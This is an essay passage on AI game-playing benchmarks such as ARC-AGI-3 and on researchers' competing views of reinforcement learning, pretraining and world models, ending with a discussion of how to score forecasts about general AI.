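Games are one way to test how well these models act outside maths and coding. In early 2025 Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat three gym leaders in Pokémon Red, where an older Claude had failed to leave the first house. That May, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue, helped by software that gave it information from the game's memory. By July 2026, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten Pokémon FireRed.

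Finishing a Pokémon game takes thousands of decisions, so it is a reasonable test of whether a model can keep to a long plan. But the web is full of guides to these games, which makes them a poor test of whether the model can handle something new.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games, avoids this problem. The ARC Prize Foundation designed the games to be unfamiliar and gives players no instructions, so they have to work out the controls, rules and goal by experiment. People with no preparation solved all 135 games, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

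The score depends on the number of actions as well as on success. At launch, the human standard was the second-best of ten first-time players, and a model's score on each level it completed was:

$$\min\left(1,\ \left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{model's actions}}\right)^2\right)$$

If the human needed 10 actions, a model that needs 20 gets 25% and one that needs 100 gets 1%. A very low score can therefore mean that a model finishes some levels but wastes many moves, and part of any later rise may come from wasting fewer.

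ARC Prize runs its main comparison with its Standard harness, the program that connects a model to the game. The best score at the March 2026 release was 0.50%, for Claude Opus 4.6, after ARC Prize revised its first figures. By September the record was 62.7%.

| Model | Standard harness | With its developer's context settings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Not reported |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | Not reported |
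| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3%, in OpenAI's own test |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Sol scored 7.8% on the benchmark, about 18 times the score of GPT-5.5, which had been released three months earlier. People reliably scored above 90%. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, the newsletter writer Alberto called Sol's result "scandalously bad and scandalously good" and predicted that models would master the benchmark by the end of the year if the trend continued.

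### Why Astra has two scores

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains why Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. In the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compresses long histories to fit in the context.

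In the Standard harness, Astra retains little more than its written notes from one move to the next. If it works out why a door opened but writes down only that the door is open, it may have to solve the same puzzle again. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, far above its best Standard score. On games that Astra solved in both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time.

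The higher score does not depend on a solution written for these games. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, rules out harnesses built for the benchmark but accepts general settings that any customer can use, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He acknowledges that comparisons are less fair when settings differ between companies.

Astra's score of 99.9% is a fair measure of what it can do with the features its customers have. The Standard scores are better for measuring progress since March, because every model gets the same harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises the widespread comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which mixes the two tests. On 28 October, EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) still gave Astra's results as 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the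 Provider Adapter.

### How Astra plays, and what it may have practised

In the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This baseline is the median player who completed the level, an easier standard than the second-best of ten. Even so, ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people on levels they completed.

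Astra's notes record positions, rules and plans in a compact shorthand, such as "P=(24,20), empty, facing west". In another test, ARC Prize let Astra run its own code. In a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols, then checked its predictions against what happened. The result was a fairly literal world model, which Astra built during play in code that people can read.

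It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from practice on similar puzzles. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public, so it could have trained the model with RL on games of the same kind. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raises this possibility but gives no direct evidence for it.

The article reports a test on Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It did very well on a puzzle with common mechanics, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on one that combined its rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this fits training on a particular genre of game, though two puzzles are weak evidence. If he is right, the improvement on ARC-AGI-3 would support the forecast's idea that ability comes from practice in varied environments, but the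 ARC-AGI-3 score would be a weaker measure of how a model handles something new.

ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is a general AI. The games in ARC-AGI-3 follow fixed rules, have definite goals and wait for the player to move. The games SIMA 2 plays keep running while the agent decides, and a high score on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't show that Astra could play them with a keyboard and mouse.

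## How researchers judge the forecast now

By 2026 the most capable agents learned partly from reward, but they started from human text. Researchers who agree about this still disagree about what it means for the forecast. Andrej Karpathy thinks the field tried to build agents before it had a suitable starting point. David Silver and Richard Sutton, who co-wrote *Reward is enough*, think learning from experience will overtake learning from people. DeepMind's SIMA team describes merging the two approaches, and Yann LeCun thinks both sides neglect world models.

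### "You have to get the language model first"

In October 2025, Karpathy told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy*, that the years of RL on games had been "a misstep". His criticism covers his own work on Universe at OpenAI. He never saw how playing games would lead to an AI that could do a job like accounting. He said his own project, an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse, was closer to useful work but "way too early", because random key presses so rarely earn a reward. Developers now train computer-using agents on top of a language model, which already has the representations that his agent lacked.

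He still wants both agents and RL, but he objects to the order of the work. He points out that a zebra can run within minutes of birth, which it can't have learned by trial and error. Engineers don't know how to rerun the evolution that prepared the zebra, but they can train a network to imitate the internet. He calls this pretraining "crappy evolution", a practical way to reach the point where RL starts to work.

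Patel replied that human DNA holds about three gigabytes, far too little to specify every connection in a brain, so evolution seems to supply a way of learning, while pretraining supplies knowledge. Karpathy answered that pretraining both stores facts and builds the circuits that let a model learn from examples in its prompt. He suspects that the facts hold models back, and would like to remove many of them and keep a "cognitive core" that can solve problems. This core would be fairly close to the general learner described in the forecast, except that he would use human data to produce it.

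OpenAI's Minecraft experiment supports Karpathy's view that pretraining should come before RL, because RL worked there only after pretraining. But "misstep" is a little harsh, because OpenAI could not have built Universe's agents on a modern language model in 2016, a year before the transformer was introduced. The work on games also had a lasting use, since DeepSeek's GRPO is a modified version of PPO, the algorithm used to train OpenAI Five.

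### Silver and Sutton expect human data to run out

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) concede that the RL agents of the 2010s "did not leap the gap" from simulators, where problems are closed and rewards exact, to the real world. Human data then let AI handle a wide range of tasks, and most of the field dropped the older approach. In their view, the field also lost the ability of agents like AlphaZero to discover strategies that no person had taught them.

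Silver and Sutton argue that developers have used up most of the human data that could still improve a strong model, or soon will, and that human data can't contain discoveries people haven't made yet. They suggest that a model trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, while one trained on thought from 300 years ago would have used Newton's laws. People got past each stage by testing their ideas against the world, and Silver and Sutton think an AI has to do the same.

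Their agent would learn continuously for months or years and act through computers, sensors and laboratory equipment. Its reward would come from the measured consequences of its actions, whereas many language models learn from a person's opinion of an answer. If a user wanted to get fitter, for example, a neural network could combine heart rate, sleep and steps into a reward, then adjust how much each counted if the user was unhappy with the results.

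The main evidence for the forecast is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that writes mathematical proofs in a formal language. It started with about 100,000 proofs by people and generated another 100 million through reinforcement learning. This shows how far experience can extend a small amount of human data, but not that an agent can do without that data. AlphaProof also works in a field where a formal system can check every step, which is impossible for most of what people want from AI.

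Sutton goes further than the joint paper. In September 2025 he told Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, that a language model is the wrong place to start even if RL follows. Patel had suggested that imitation lets a model get some answers right, which reward can then strengthen. Sutton replied that prior knowledge has to be a first guess about something that can turn out to be true or false, and that there is no true answer to what one should say next. He also cited his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which argues that methods that scale with computation eventually beat those that rely on human knowledge. He accepts that starting from human knowledge can be harmless in principle, but thinks that in practice researchers become attached to it and fall behind.

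Patel's suggestion describes well how DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, where a program checked the model's answers for correctness. The example of ancient physics is also a better argument for experiments than for random weights, because the physicists who replaced Newton's theory had learned it first.

By 2026 Sutton had founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast from the venture capital firm Sequoia, Sutton says that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends", and Javed has no objection to any amount of pretraining. They object to freezing a model's weights once people start to use it. Sutton doubts that future robots will learn from scratch, since it would be easier to copy an experienced robot and let the copy keep learning.

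### Silver's company bets on no pretraining

Silver seems to have moved in the opposite direction. After leaving DeepMind, he became a director of the London company Ineffable Intelligence in January 2026. Huang and Lin, who are investors in the company, write in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that he is building a "superlearner" that will discover everything from its own experience, from basic movement to major intellectual breakthroughs. They summarize the method as "No pre-training. No imitation." That is very close to the original forecast, though the wording is Huang and Lin's.

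Sovereign AI (2026), a British government fund that has also invested, describes the weaker aim of learning beyond the limits of human-generated data. AlphaProof arguably did that after starting from human proofs. Silver himself explained, in a 2025 talk reported by Physics World, that giving an AI what people already know doesn't answer "the deepest question for AI", which is how it can learn to solve problems for itself. He could be right about which question is deepest even if a pretrained model becomes the first general AI.

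Ineffable raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, which Fortune (2026) calls Europe's largest seed investment. It is also working with NVIDIA on infrastructure for large-scale RL. The money and the partnership show that serious people still believe in something like the forecast. Experimental results would be better evidence, but the company's announcements have been about plans, funding and staff.

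### The SIMA team describes a merger

*SIMA 2* describes the history of agents as a series of steps in which pretraining replaced more of what an agent had to learn by acting. Researchers first trained the whole agent from scratch, and it usually failed outside its training settings. They then used image networks already trained to recognise objects, and later added pretrained representations of words and sentences. Finally, they built the entire agent from a foundation model.

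The SIMA team also keeps much of the older programme. It cites Silver and Sutton on learning through interaction, and criticises current work on vision-language-action models for putting the trained model ahead of the process of learning. Its results give good support for combining a foundation model with game training, since SIMA 2 did far better than either Gemini without game training or SIMA 1, which had no large language model.

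However, calling an agent a merger can accurately describe how engineers built it without settling who was right. Human players produced most of SIMA 2's game data, and developers introduced reward only after the agent could play. The idea of steady replacement also leaves out racing drones and walking robots, which developers still train from scratch. Silver and Sutton themselves expect something close to a merger, in which the era of experience combines AlphaZero's ability to discover with the breadth that came from human data.

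### LeCun puts the world model at the centre

LeCun has given RL a small role since at least 2016, when he compared intelligence to a cake. Learning to predict unlabelled data was the cake, learning from labelled examples was the icing, and RL was the cherry. He ranked them by how much information each gives a model to learn from. A reward is a single, occasional number, while every frame of a video gives a model a great deal to predict.

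In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), LeCun proposed an agent that plans with a learned world model:

$$\hat{s}_{k+1} = P(\hat{s}_k, a_k), \qquad \min_{a_0,\ldots,a_{H-1}} \sum_{k=1}^{H} C(\hat{s}_k)$$

Here $P$ predicts the next situation from the current one and an action, and $C$ is the cost of a situation, such as the distance from a goal. The agent searches for the sequence of $H$ actions with the lowest predicted total cost. Unlike Genie, the model predicts an abstract summary of the scene, so it can predict that a car will turn left without predicting every leaf on the trees behind it.

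Meta tested part of this idea in 2025 with V-JEPA 2. The model learned from more than a million hours of video and then from less than 62 hours of robot recordings. A robot arm could use it to pick up and place unfamiliar objects in new laboratories by planning towards a picture of the goal, without reward or training on that task. Dreamer 4's results in Minecraft also fit the cake analogy fairly well, because pretraining the world model helped the agent more than later practice with reward.

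The best reply to LeCun is that moving objects on a table is a narrow skill, while the broadest agents of 2026 are language models trained further with reinforcement learning, the combination he rates lowest. His agent also needs someone to define its cost function, which for a goal like "tidy the kitchen" is about as hard as defining a reward.

### Where general ability comes from

Sutton and LeCun agree more than their reputations suggest, since both want an agent to learn mostly by predicting what happens. Sutton told Patel that an agent learns its model of the world from everything it senses, and that reward is a small but crucial part of that model. Karpathy thinks predicting what people wrote can also build general problem-solving ability, which Sutton denies.

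Sutton argues that training makes a network solve the problems it has seen, but nothing in the method makes it generalise well to others. "We're not seeing transfer anywhere," he said. When a network does generalise, he credits researchers who tried different designs until one worked. Patel mentioned models that had progressed from simple sums to olympiad mathematics. Sutton answered that nobody knows exactly what was in their training data, so nobody can tell how much they generalised.

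That is a reasonable objection to most tests of language models. But GPT-6 Astra's results on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 make Sutton's claim hard to defend, even if practice on similar puzzles explains some of the score.

RL has the same problem. Patel relayed the philosopher Toby Ord's point that DeepMind had to train MuZero separately for each game. Sutton replied that MuZero's developers had never tried to make one agent for every game, and that for a person chess and Atari are just different situations in one world. His reply explains why the evidence is missing, but an agent that learned from scratch to play chess, read a web page and use a keyboard would be far more convincing.

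### Whether RL can exceed its starting point

People use "exceed" in two senses. A model can solve problems that its pretrained version could not, or it can do better than the people whose data it learned from. Yue and colleagues' finding that pretrained models catch up when given enough attempts concerns the first sense. Silver and Sutton are mainly concerned with the limits of human knowledge, which is the second. A model could exceed its pretrained version without outperforming those people, or the reverse.

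Silver and Sutton's best example of a system passing the human limit was AlphaProof, which they contrasted with weaker "human-centric" systems. A few months later, Patel pointed out that language models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics is different because working out the consequences of assumptions is more like ordinary planning, whereas an agent has to learn about the physical world from experience. If he is right, AlphaProof is also weak evidence about learning in the physical world.

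Karpathy accepts that RL can find solutions no person would think of. He objects that it is inefficient, because a long attempt yields only a single number, which he compares to "sucking supervision through a straw". Using a language model to score each step would provide more information, but in one case he described, the model being trained got full marks for the nonsense string "dhdhdhdh". He thinks such a judge may work for 10 or 20 steps of training, but not 1,000.

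This is a serious problem for Silver and Sutton's fitness example, where a neural network also calculates the reward. They answer that the user's feedback will correct it over time. That may work when the user can feel the result, as with fitness, but a user can't easily notice a subtle error in a scientific experiment.

### Whether learned worlds can replace real ones

Sutton and Javed think the world is vastly more complex than any agent, and Sutton calls every simulation of it "microscopic". Their interviewer, Sonya Huang, objected that some newer self-driving companies had trained mostly in simulation and then adjusted their systems for real roads. Javed asked how many engineers had built the simulator and kept correcting it. He also wants agents to learn in simulators, but in ones they build from their own experience and can correct when a prediction fails.

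DeepMind's Genie learns from video, which removes much of the engineering Javed complains about. But when SIMA 2 practised in Genie 3, its actions could not correct Genie's mistakes. Hafner and colleagues' plan to update Dreamer 4's model with a little real experience is closer to what Javed wants. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether developers can train a world model once, on other people's recordings, or have to keep updating it as the agent acts.

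Sutton also claimed on the podcast that no system in the field had learned a model and then planned with it, but MuZero had done this. Javed immediately narrowed the claim to models that use concepts the agent has discovered for itself, which is easier to defend.

Sutton and Silver may disagree here as well. Huang and Lin write that Ineffable's agent will learn in "a world built to teach it". If people build that world, its limits could become the agent's limits, as happened in XLand.

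### One forecast, two scores

Suppose that in 2019 someone gave an 80% chance to the statement "the first general AI will be a reinforcement learning agent". The Brier score, a common way to grade forecasts, is the squared difference between the probability $p$ and the outcome $o$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

$$\text{Brier score} = (p - o)^2$$

Lower is better, and anyone who answers 50% gets 0.25 whatever happens. People don't agree that a general AI exists yet, so suppose for the example that a panel of judges accepts one of 2026's language-model agents. The score then depends on what the panel takes the statement to mean:

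| Meaning of the statement | Outcome | Forecaster who gave 80% | Sceptic who gave 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers trained it from scratch by RL | False | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Developers trained it by reward in environments | True | 0.04 | 0.64 |

The forecaster and the sceptic swap scores between the two rows, even though the AI is the same in both. If the panel gives the broad meaning a weight of $q$ and averages the scores, the forecaster gets $0.64 - 0.60q$, which beats a coin toss only when $q$ is above 0.65.

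A single probability also doesn't show how many claims have to be true at once. Someone who gave each of the forecast's five claims an 80% chance, and thought they were independent, should have given all five together only $0.8^5$, or about 33%. People who remember that person as 80% sure of the whole forecast will judge them too harshly when one claim fails.

### The danger of a forecast that can't fail

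A broad enough reading of the forecast gives the forecaster credit for almost any useful AI. In a footnote, Silver and Sutton define an RL algorithm as one that learns to achieve a goal by trial and error, and they allow the learning to happen in the model's context, without changing its weights. Voyager would then count, since GPT-4 rewrote its Minecraft programs after seeing error messages. A chatbot that corrects an answer after the user points out a mistake might count too. "Environment" can also be read broadly enough to include a single maths question with a program that checks the answer.

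Reading the forecast so strictly that any human contribution counts against it is just as unhelpful, because the forecast could then never have come true. Even OpenAI Five and the XLand agents depended on choices people had made by hand.

The forecaster should state, before anyone knows the result, whether the AI may start from a pretrained model, who decides that it is general, and what "mainly trained by reward" means. That last definition needs a unit of measurement. AlphaProof learned almost entirely from its own experience when measured by number of proofs. Pretraining took most of the computing time for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, but not for Cursor's Composer 1.5.

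Researchers can no longer do this for forecasts from 2016 or 2019, but they can still rely on what each person wrote at the time and read a rival forecast the same way. One rival forecast is that the first general AI would only answer questions. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that advanced AI could be a tool like Google Maps, which works out a route for a person to drive.

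In early 2023 the rival forecast, that AI systems would only answer questions, looked strong because ChatGPT mostly wrote answers for people to act on. By 2026 the leading models were running commands, editing code and operating computers. A forecaster who gave 80% probability to agents that act would now score better than one who gave the same probability to systems that only answer. The agent forecast deserves credit because it could easily have been wrong.

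The forecast deserves much less credit for predicting that reward would play some part in training. OpenAI trained the original ChatGPT with RL on human ratings, so even a system that only answered questions learned from reward. If both forecasts come true under a given reading, researchers can't use that reading to tell which forecaster understood more.
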